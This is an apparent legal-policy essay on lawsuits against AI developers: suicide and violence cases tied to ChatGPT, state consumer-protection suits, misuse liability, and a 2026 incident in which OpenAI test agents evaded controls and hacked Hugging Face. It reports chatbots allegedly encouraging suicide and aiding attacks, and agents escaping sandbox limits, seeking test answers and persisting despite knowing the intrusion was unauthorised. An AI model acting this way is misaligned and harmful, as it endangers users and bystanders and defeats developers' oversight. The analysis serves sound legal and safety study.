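One of the newest cases lacks the evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts that OpenAI relies on in *Raine*. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026 after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly persuaded him that life was suffering. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) state that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This removes one alternative explanation but does not establish that ChatGPT was responsible, because investigations sometimes miss the causes of a suicide.

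### What OpenAI changed, and what else was pressing

OpenAI did not wait for a court to resolve any of this. Its main changes fall at these points in the litigation:

| Date | OpenAI's change | The lawsuits | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Post about safeguards for users in distress | The Raines sue the same day | *New York Times* article about Adam's death |
| September 29, 2025 | Parental controls | *Raine* is five weeks old | Federal inquiry, Senate hearing, letter from two attorneys general, California bill |
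| January 20, 2026 | Age prediction | Request for coordination pending | California's companion-chatbot law takes effect; Character.AI has already restricted teenagers |
| February 13, 2026 | Withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Court has just coordinated twelve cases | Newer models have replaced it for most users |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | About two dozen private suits, and one by Florida | Meta settles with the states |

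The post appeared so close to the filing that coincidence is unlikely. It described safeguards OpenAI hoped to improve and parental controls it was planning, but it did not itself change ChatGPT. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reports that a spokesperson also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but did not address the Raines' specific allegations. The newspaper article would have forced OpenAI to respond to the death even without a lawsuit.

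Of OpenAI's changes, parental controls have the clearest connection to the lawsuit. The Raines asked for them in their August 26 complaint, and OpenAI promised them the same day and launched them 34 days later. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, limit the hours of use, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI had presumably begun some of this work before the suit was filed, and officials also put heavy pressure on the company that September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, demanded information from OpenAI and six other companies about chatbots' effects on children. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, wrote to the company about the deaths, and Matthew Raine testified in the Senate. Some of this attention came from the lawsuit itself,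 so the suit probably led OpenAI to release the controls sooner, though partly through officials who had read about it.

The link to the lawsuits is weaker for age prediction, which estimates from a user's behaviour whether they are under 18 and applies stricter settings if so. OpenAI announced the plan on September 16, 2025, the day of the Senate hearing, and launched it nearly five months after the Raines sued. The Raines had asked for age verification for every user, but OpenAI asks for proof only from adults whom the software has mistaken for minors. California's law had taken effect less than three weeks before the launch, so compliance explains the change at least as well as the litigation does.

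The dates suggest that lawsuits alone don't explain why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5, 19 days before the Raines sued. It restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days because many of them complained, and left it available for almost six months after the Raines sued. When OpenAI announced the final withdrawal on January 29, 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The lawsuits had made GPT-4o a liability, and the hearing on coordination took place the day after the announcement, but dropping an old model that few people used would have made commercial sense anyway.

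ChatGPT for Teens is the hardest change to attribute. By August 2026, OpenAI faced private suits and a state suit, and it also had Meta's example to consider. Any of these could have led it to offer teenagers a separate product.

California's rules of evidence gave OpenAI a reason not to add parental controls. Rule 407, which protected Character.AI when it restricted its app, applies only in federal court, and the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version does not cover strict liability. The Raines may therefore be able to use the controls before a jury as evidence that the earlier design was defective. OpenAI added them anyway, so the pressure to act must have outweighed this risk.

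Most of these changes protect minors, although three of the five people who died in the first eight cases were adults. The family of an adult who dies can also win large damages, so a company responding only to its liability would have little reason to concentrate on teenagers. Officials and journalists, by contrast, have focused on children. OpenAI also made some changes for all users. In October 2025, for example, it updated its default model, with advice from clinicians, to respond better to people in distress.

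OpenAI also chose changes it could make and revise on its own. None of them included the independent monitor the Raines had requested to check whether the safeguards worked. A company has little reason to volunteer for outside monitoring, so the Raines would probably need a settlement or an injunction to get it.

The Habib case suggests why such checks matter. Mathias died after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age prediction and had withdrawn GPT-4o. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he asked in March 2026 whether he should kill himself. If that is accurate, the changes did not prevent at least one serious failure. Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up, and The San Francisco Focal quotes Mathias's father as saying that the family were not worried about ChatGPT. Discovery could show whether the age-prediction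 software had identified Mathias as a minor.

### Could damages alone explain the changes?

A rough calculation helps to separate the fear of damages from other pressures. Assume that OpenAI's annual revenue is $13 billion, which is about what press reports gave for 2025, and that each successful suit costs it $10 million. No verdict yet supports that second figure, but it is a plausible amount for the death of a young person. The results depend heavily on the number of suits and on punitive damages:

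| Assumption | Total cost | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* alone succeeds | $10 million | 0.08% |
| 50 suits, of which 40% succeed | $200 million | 1.5% |
| All 50 suits succeed | $500 million | 3.8% |
| All 50 succeed, with punitive damages of nine times compensation | $5 billion | 38% |

When OpenAI promised parental controls, *Raine* was the only suit of this kind against it. Losing would have cost OpenAI about seven hours' revenue, so the expected damages cannot explain the promise. The punitive damages in the last row would be serious for any company, but OpenAI would owe that much only if every plaintiff won and every jury found egregious conduct. The multiple of nine is near the upper limit that the US Supreme Court has usually tolerated. OpenAI's revenue has also grown since 2025, so all the percentages are now smaller.

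Comparing the claims with OpenAI's revenue helps show whether the suits threaten its survival. Under the Hand formula, however, whether they justify a safeguard depends on whether it costs less than the liability it prevents. If the protections for teenagers reduced revenue by 0.5%, or $65 million a year, they would pay for themselves by preventing seven successful $10 million claims a year. That is conceivable, since the number of coordinated suits rose from 12 to 33 in ten months. Fear of future claims could therefore explain cheap safeguards, even though the existing claims are small relative to OpenAI's revenue. It would not explain a safeguard that cost 10% of revenue, which would have to prevent 130 such claims a year.

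Reputation could easily matter more than either. The Raines allege that the launch of GPT-4o helped raise OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion. If publicity about teenagers' deaths reduced that valuation by only 1%, the owners would lose $3 billion, six times the compensation in all 50 suits. That estimate is speculative, but concern about reputation fits the speed of OpenAI's first response better than expected damages do.

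### The states' consumer-protection suits

State governments have since added a kind of claim that could cost OpenAI far more per user. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, in what Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first such suit by a state. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so", a response to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. OpenAI had introduced those controls five weeks after an earlier lawsuit, and they became part of Florida's case because the company had advertised them.

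Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Texas sued under its own consumer-protection law on October 23, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. OpenAI therefore has to defend similar claims in ten states, with no single judge handling them all as in California.

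A consumer-protection claim differs from a tort claim mainly in what the plaintiff must prove. The Raines have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in their son's death. A state can generally win by showing that a company made statements likely to mislead consumers, even if it cannot identify anyone the statements harmed. The state therefore almost entirely avoids the problem of proving what caused a suicide. The states still describe suicides and violence in their complaints, but as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were false.

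Tort damages compensate a particular loss, whereas many consumer-protection statutes set a penalty for each violation. Florida's statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 Florida families who saw a misleading safety claim as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion, twice the compensation in all 50 private suits in the table. Judges have wide discretion over how to count violations and rarely impose the maximum, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. Even so, the possibility of such a large penalty gives a state much more bargaining power than a single family has. States can also seek injunctions, and OpenAI had seen from Meta's settlement in August that such suits can end in changes to a product.

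These suits also cover conduct that would rarely give an individual a claim. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states criticise OpenAI for rushing safety tests and breaking a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents. A user would struggle to show that a broken research pledge had injured them, but a state can argue that the pledge misled the public.

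However, a company can avoid some deception claims by improving its safety practice or by saying less about it. If OpenAI had never published the pledge, the states could not accuse it of breaking it. State laws also prohibit unfair practices, which can include a dangerous design regardless of what the company said. But a court would then have to decide how much safety fairness requires, which raises the same questions about reasonable care that make the private suits slow.

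## Shootings and killings by users: negligence for foreseeable misuse

The Raines and Megan Garcia sued over the deaths of their children, who had used the chatbots. Other suits concern people whom a ChatGPT user killed, wounded or stalked. These victims never accepted OpenAI's terms of service, and most had no way of knowing what the user was discussing with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs' lawyers rely heavily on negligence, and in particular on foreseeable misuse, meaning harmful use that a product's maker could reasonably have expected.

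### The killings and the lawsuits

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The executor of her estate, First County Bank, sued OpenAI that December in a California state court. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that Microsoft is also a defendant. Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court later that month. His estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him, over hundreds of hours of conversation, that his mother was trying to kill him, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

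In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case, arguing that it duplicated the state litigation (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case*, 2026). Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13. A federal court can give way to a similar state case only in exceptional circumstances (Daily Journal, 2026), and Seeborg doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. ChatGPT might have encouraged Soelberg's violence towards his mother but not towards himself, and OpenAI might have known about only one of these risks. Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death, but his order let the son's case continue while the state court had paused the mother's case along with the rest of the coordinated proceeding.

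The second group of suits concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on the place and time that would put the most people at risk and on his choice of gun and ammunition (Fortune, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, sued in May 2026. A survivor sued in August, naming more than a dozen OpenAI affiliates (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

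The largest group of cases comes from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its software flagged it for what a complaint calls "gun violence activity and planning" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). The company considered telling the police but did not, and she opened a second account. Seven families sued in San Francisco's federal court in April. Thirty more complaints followed on September 2, from students, teachers and a principal who were at the school (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

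The province sued in the same court on September 21. Its lawyers allege that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about Van Rootselaar and that managers overruled them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). They also allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its protections were inadequate and unenforced. The province wants money for the community, including for a school to replace the one where the shooting took place.

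That request may be hard to win. American courts often refuse to let a government recover the cost of ordinary public services from the person who made them necessary. Replacing a school is different from an ordinary service such as a police call-out, but the province chose to demolish the old building, so OpenAI can argue that it didn't cause that expense. Attorney General Niki Sharma has compared the case to the province's litigation against opioid manufacturers, according to CP24 (2026), but there British Columbia could use a 2018 statute that gave it a direct claim for its health-care costs. It does not appear to have a similar statute for AI.

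### When a defendant answers for another person's crime

If a shop sells a hammer to a man who kills his neighbour with it, the neighbour's family cannot normally sue the shop, even though everyone knows people sometimes use hammers as weapons. That might change if he had told the cashier his plan. Courts decide these cases by asking whether the defendant owed the victim a duty, what it could foresee, whether the crime broke the chain of causation, and whether more care would have prevented the harm.

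American law generally imposes no duty to stop someone else's crime or to warn its victim. But a defendant who helped create the danger owes reasonable care. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced a car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because it could foresee that its contest would make young listeners drive recklessly. Adams's estate can argue similarly that ChatGPT made her son more dangerous.

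A defendant that did not create the danger usually has a duty only if it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman whom the psychologist could readily have identified. Two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which may include telling the police.

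The same court limited this duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a boy who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents because the boy had not threatened an identifiable child. A Florida appeals court went further in 1991 and declined to impose the *Tarasoff* duty on a psychiatrist.

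Both limits help OpenAI in the mass shooting cases. Lior (2026) argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* for extending therapists' duty to protect or warn to AI companies. Users confide in ChatGPT as patients confide in therapists, and OpenAI can close their accounts. But a therapist has examined the patient and is trained to judge the danger, whereas OpenAI may have only a few messages from someone who could be writing a crime novel.

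OpenAI had much clearer notice in a stalking case. According to the court filing that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, OpenAI cut off a man's access, then restored it the next day and apologised to him. His former girlfriend later reported him by name and described how ChatGPT was helping him to harass her. OpenAI allegedly called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. The cases therefore differ greatly in what the company knew:

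| Victims | What ChatGPT allegedly contributed | What OpenAI allegedly knew |
|---|---|---|
| Suzanne Adams | Confirmed her son's delusions about her | GPT-4o could harm mentally ill users |
| People at Florida State | Information about timing, location and weapons | Some user would eventually plan an attack |
| People at Tumbler Ridge | Not public, because OpenAI has not released the conversations | This user had discussed gun violence |
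| The stalking victim | Encouraged and assisted the harassment | The names of the user and his target |

If OpenAI knows only that some users will be violent, the law may require reasonable safeguards in ChatGPT, but it does not require a warning, because OpenAI would not know whom to warn or about whom. Even a claim over missing safeguards can fail if the violence was too hard to foresee. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), parents whose children died in a Kentucky school shooting sued the makers of video games and a film that the killer had enjoyed. A federal appeals court held that his reaction was too idiosyncratic to foresee. But a game maker sells the same game to everyone and never hears from most players, while ChatGPT answers each user individually and OpenAI can inspect the conversation.

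OpenAI can also argue that the killer's free decision broke the chain of causation. Courts used to accept this argument readily. Today most hold that a crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar who walks in. The argument is even weaker in the Soelberg case, because the estates contend that ChatGPT helped destroy his ability to judge what was real.

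The victims must then prove that reasonable care would have prevented the crime. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence claims to depend on this issue. This is hard for the Tumbler Ridge families to prove because almost eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. If the RCMP had a 60% chance of acting on a report, and its action had a 50% chance of preventing the attack, a report would have had only a 30% chance of preventing it. The families generally need to show a chance above 50%. If the two chances were 90% and 70%, the combined chance would be 63% and the families could win. Evidence about what the RCMP already knew could therefore decide the case.

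A plaintiff who wins may not recover all damages from OpenAI. Under California law, a careless defendant pays only its percentage of damages for grief, pain and similar losses. If a jury assigned 90% of the fault to the killer and 10% to OpenAI, OpenAI would owe $2 million of a $20 million award for such losses. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997) that a careless property owner could not reduce its share by blaming an intentional criminal. If that rule covers OpenAI, it could owe the full $20 million in Florida, so the same safeguard would be worth ten times as much to it there.

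### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

In September 2026, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the Florida State gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It added in October that it was not liable for a criminal's use of factual information. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends this position on the grounds that ChatGPT gave neutral answers to questions that were not obviously murderous.

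This is persuasive for each question taken alone, since a hunter might ask about ammunition and a student might ask when a campus building is busy. But authorities say that ChatGPT also told Ikner that an attack can attract more media attention if it involves children, PBS reported. A jury could conclude that a reasonable company would have built software to recognise such questions in combination. To show that the misuse was foreseeable, Joshi's lawyers also argue that OpenAI's nonprofit parent was founded on the premise that these models needed strong guardrails, according to CyberScoop.

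Joshi has also replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. The closest precedent is probably *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a contract killer followed a manual for hit men. An appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI has made no such concession. Joshi would therefore do better to challenge OpenAI's lack of monitoring than its publication of facts about guns.

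OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge cases heard in a different court. Weichel reports that it moved to dismiss dozens of the claims in September because they involve British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and because many witnesses and records are there. Sharma answers that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the user. Both arguments have merit. The reviewers and managers can explain why OpenAI didn't report the user, but only Canadian witnesses can explain what the police would have done. American judges also give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court.

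Where the cases are heard greatly affects what OpenAI might have to pay. Canada caps damages for pain and suffering, and the families' law firm put the country's largest punitive award at $1.5 million, according to GX94 Radio. The firm also said that murdered children's estates cannot bring these claims in British Columbia, and that their families can usually recover nothing. Moving the cases to British Columbia would therefore remove most of the financial pressure on OpenAI, even if it lost.

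As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the motions in either the Florida State or the Tumbler Ridge cases.

### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI has changed how it reports threats, but a lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge did not prompt the change. The company said in the post it published the day the Raines sued, in August 2025, that its reviewers might contact the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Its staff had concluded two months earlier that Van Rootselaar's account did not meet the threshold.

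The *Wall Street Journal* revealed this decision about ten days after the shooting, and Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. On February 26, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the government that it had made its criteria more flexible and would now consider contacting the police even if a user had not discussed the target, method and timing of an attack. It said it would have reported Van Rootselaar under the new criteria, and promised Canadian police a direct contact.

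The letter came 16 days after the shooting and 11 days before the parents of a wounded girl brought the suit that Fortune (2026) describes. Press coverage and pressure from ministers are therefore the most likely causes of the change, although it is unclear how much of it OpenAI had made before the shooting. The company must also have expected suits, since the Soelberg estates had sued it two months earlier. The lawsuits could still obtain Van Rootselaar's conversations, which OpenAI has refused to give the province, because a judge could order their release in discovery.

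Reasonable care cannot mean reporting every user the software flags. Suppose 100 of 100 million users are planning an attack, and the software identifies 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It would produce about 100,000 false alarms, more than 1,000 for each attacker it correctly identified. Reporting everyone flagged would overwhelm the police with useless tips and expose many innocent people to investigation.

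The calculation changes once human reviewers find a user alarming. Suppose reporting one such user costs $20,000 in police time and harm to a possibly innocent person, and a school shooting causes $100 million of harm. Under the Hand formula, OpenAI should report the user if doing so lowers the chance of a shooting by more than 1 in 5,000. A visit from the RCMP might well have achieved that reduction. But the same report would still fall far short of the 50% chance of preventing the shooting that the families need to prove causation, so OpenAI could have been careless and still not be liable.

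A duty based on what OpenAI knows can also discourage it from monitoring users' conversations, since the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a strong argument only because its employees read the shooter's. Negligence law reduces this problem because a company can be liable for what it reasonably should have known, but courts have not decided how much monitoring this standard requires.

The stalking case produced the quickest court order. The woman sued in April 2026, and within about a week Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That is faster than any statute works, but the order covered only one user, whom OpenAI had already suspended, and did not require the company to handle other victims' reports differently.

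### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The same questions would arise if a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers or make a pathogen. The developer would probably not know the attacker's name, so a duty to warn would rarely apply. Plaintiffs would have to argue that the company released a dangerous model without reasonable safeguards. Businesses that only lost money might have no claim. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court denied recovery to local businesses that lost income after a huge leak but suffered no injury or property damage.

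Reasonable care would probably include testing before release what help the model can give, blocking clearly dangerous requests, watching for users who split such a request into harmless-looking parts, and protecting the model from theft. It is harder to say how far a company must restrict legitimate users. Defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions about software flaws, so a model that refuses all of these questions can't help defenders repair the flaws. One compromise is to verify users before giving them access to the most dangerous capabilities.

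Competitors' practice would be important evidence here. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's April 2026 statement that one of its models had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser". Anthropic initially offered that model only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software first. If a rival released an equally capable model to everyone and a criminal used it to attack a hospital, the plaintiffs could ask why the rival had not taken the same precaution.

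Developers' public statements about risk also make it hard for them to call an attack unforeseeable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. A plaintiff could use that statement to establish foreseeability. But Anthropic could use the same document to show that it took the risk seriously, because it added stricter safeguards at the same time. Such a document is most damaging to a company that identified a danger and did little about it.

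A report's test results can also help prove or disprove causation. Suppose 10% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task using the internet alone, and 30% complete it with the model. Of every 30 who succeed with the model, 20 would have failed without it. The chance that any one of them needed the model is therefore about 67%, which meets the usual standard of "more likely than not". If only 15% succeed with the model, the chance is 33% and the plaintiff probably loses. Courts have used similar reasoning in toxic chemical cases, sometimes requiring evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease.

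A developer can weaken this evidence by skipping the test or describing the results vaguely, unless a statute or an outside evaluator requires more.

### Should developers pay for all misuse?

Strict liability would avoid most of these disputes by making developers pay for harmful misuse no matter how careful they had been. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits AI better because it gives more weight to benefits that developers do not capture. A company may earn $20 a month from a scientist whose work with its model leads to a new drug, while patients and other firms receive nearly all the value.

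Suppose a model produces benefits of $10 billion a year, of which the developer receives $2 billion as profit. Criminals use the model to cause $3 billion of harm a year that no reasonable safeguard would prevent, so society gains $7 billion overall. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 billion a year and withdraw the model. Under negligence, it would owe nothing because it had taken reasonable care, and it would keep the model available. Strict liability would also give the developer reason to refuse useful biology questions, even when the refusals hurt researchers more than they reduce harm, because it pays for the harm but bears little of the researchers' loss.

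The argument is sound if developers pay for nearly all the harm, but victims of misuse often can't discover that a model was involved. If only a third of the $3 billion led to successful claims, a strictly liable developer would pay $1 billion, keep a $1 billion profit and leave the model available. Negligence also leaves victims to bear the $3 billion. If the model's total benefits were only $2.5 billion, the developer could still profit from releasing it even though society lost $500 million, unless a court found the release itself careless.

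The policy writer Dean Ball objects to broad liability, even when it is based on negligence. He argued in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, written early in 2025 before any of these killings, that courts tend to expand liability over time, that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for software, and that a few lucky plaintiffs win huge awards while others get little. He would prefer industry standards that protect companies that meet them, or contracts in which developers and customers divide the risk in advance. AI systems could negotiate these contracts, which could also provide compensation for injured bystanders.

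A reader replied below the essay that the hardest cases involve people who have no contract with the developer. Unless a careless developer compensates them, innocent victims bear the loss, even though the developer could have prevented the harm more cheaply. This reply is strong in the cases discussed here, since Suzanne Adams could not have negotiated with OpenAI, and a contract between OpenAI and a future killer would protect bystanders only if the law required it to. The reader added that high legal costs hurt victims more than developers, which is a reason to make suits cheaper rather than abolish them.

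Ball's objection is more convincing for catastrophes. He argues that liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent extreme harms, because managers tend to ignore such costs. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose no more from a $5 trillion attack than from a $50 billion one, so lawsuits would give it no additional reason to prevent the larger disaster.

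## AI agents that broke into outside systems: harm without an obvious plaintiff

In the cases so far, people harmed themselves or others after talking with a chatbot. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. A tort suit requires an injured party who is willing to sue, and this incident did not clearly produce one.

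### The July incident and OpenAI's response

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents evaded controls meant to keep them off the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. An internal research model did most of this. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the intrusion was probably unauthorised but continued, while others refused to take part. The break-in did not improve their scores, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI graded the test.

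The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, inside OpenAI. Nobody was physically hurt, but Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

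In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system by July 8 and restarted the tests, but agents regained internet access the same day. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down. By July 21, it had notified Hugging Face and publicly admitted that its agents were responsible.

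The later changes went much further. By August 26, OpenAI had paused part of the training of its newest models and put its largest planned training run on hold. It had also isolated risky tests more strictly and moved staff to security and safety work. It began requiring automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models above a set capability level whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

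No lawsuit over the break-in appears to have preceded these changes. OpenAI attributes them to the incident and to the capabilities of its next model, Astra. It also had a strong reason to act because the agents had taken control of part of its research infrastructure. A developer whose agents damaged only other companies' systems would have less reason to stop its own training.

### Why the victims might not sue

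If Hugging Face sued for negligence, breach might be the easiest element to prove. OpenAI was already monitoring models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in the tests in question. It later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Extending an existing safeguard is usually a small burden for a company, so OpenAI's failure to do so would look careless under the Hand formula.

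A bigger problem is that negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss, and Hugging Face probably spent money mainly on staff time, investigation and repairs. The company could argue that a compromised server is damaged property, but the agents do not appear to have broken any hardware.

Laws against hacking cover these costs more directly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000, including the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring a system. But it generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally, and no person at OpenAI intended the intrusion. An employer can be liable for an employee who hacks a competitor as part of the job, but courts have not settled whether a company is liable for an AI agent in the same way. The Act also bars suits for negligent design of software, which is close to what Hugging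 Face would allege.

The older tort of trespass to personal property has a similar gap. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent unwanted emails to thousands of Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court held that he was not liable because the emails did not damage the company's computers or impair how they worked. Hugging Face has a better case than Intel did because it had to rebuild servers. If an agent enters a system without changing it, the operator may have no claim.

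Products liability probably would not help either. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so the case is close to the internal use that Ramakrishnan warned products liability would not cover.

Hugging Face also has business reasons not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, credited OpenAI for cooperating, and the company joined OpenAI's programme giving trusted defenders access to its models for cybersecurity. A suit could end that cooperation, and discovery would expose weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security. Early access to a strong defensive model may well be worth more to the company than damages.

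Other developers soon reported similar events. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* listed four more incidents from press reports, and each would make a difficult tort case:

| Target | What the agent reportedly did | Developer | Likely obstacle to a suit |
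|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | Tried to break in | OpenAI | A failed attempt may cause no loss |
| Australian government health database | Gained unauthorised access | OpenAI | The loss may be only the cost of investigating |
| Philadelphia police | Submitted a false report | Anthropic | Governments often cannot recover the cost of ordinary public services |
| Georgia's vote-count data | Got past a paywall | Anthropic | The loss may be only an unpaid fee |

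According to the complaint, developers were reportedly investigating thousands of such events. If 1,000 break-ins each cost the victim $20,000, the harm totals $20 million, but the developer pays nothing because no victim has reason to spend $200,000 on a lawsuit.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law that would help victims of these incidents. One is a malfunction rule. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still find that the developer took reasonable care.

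He adapts the rule from products liability. If a new car's brakes fail on its first drive, the owner can usually reach a jury without identifying the faulty part. Negligence law already allows a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, because barrels rarely fall when people handle them carefully. AI agents have a short record, so it is hard to say that they rarely cause harm when handled carefully. The proposed rule lets the plaintiff point to the agent's conduct instead. An employee who broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test would plainly have committed a crime.

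Inferring carelessness from a break-in is fair only if care reduces the risk enough. Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers are careless. If 10% of the careless developers and 2% of the careful ones have an agent break into an outside system, that is 30 careless and 14 careful developers, so about 68% of those with a break-in are careless. If the rate among careful developers is 6% instead, the share falls to 42%, and a break-in alone no longer makes carelessness more likely than not.

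OpenAI's results suggest that care can make a large difference. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI could reply that it reduced the safeguards deliberately, because safeguards can suppress the dangerous abilities that the test is meant to measure. That is a good reason to leave out some protections, but not monitoring, which could have run without changing what the test measured.

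The malfunction rule alone would do little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI's published account contains plenty of evidence of breach. Hugging Face would benefit more from Ramakrishnan's other proposal, which would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The malfunction rule would be more useful to the university library, which has no way of knowing how OpenAI ran its tests. No court appears to have adopted either proposal for AI agents.

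Neither change helps a victim who cannot identify the developer. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its own agents until July 20. If admitting responsibility made a jury trial much more likely, the next developer might be slower to investigate or to tell the victim. A legal duty to report incidents would address this problem more directly.

### The lawsuit to stop more capable models

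Four nonprofits tried to address the lack of an obvious plaintiff by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are seeking an injunction rather than damages under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices.

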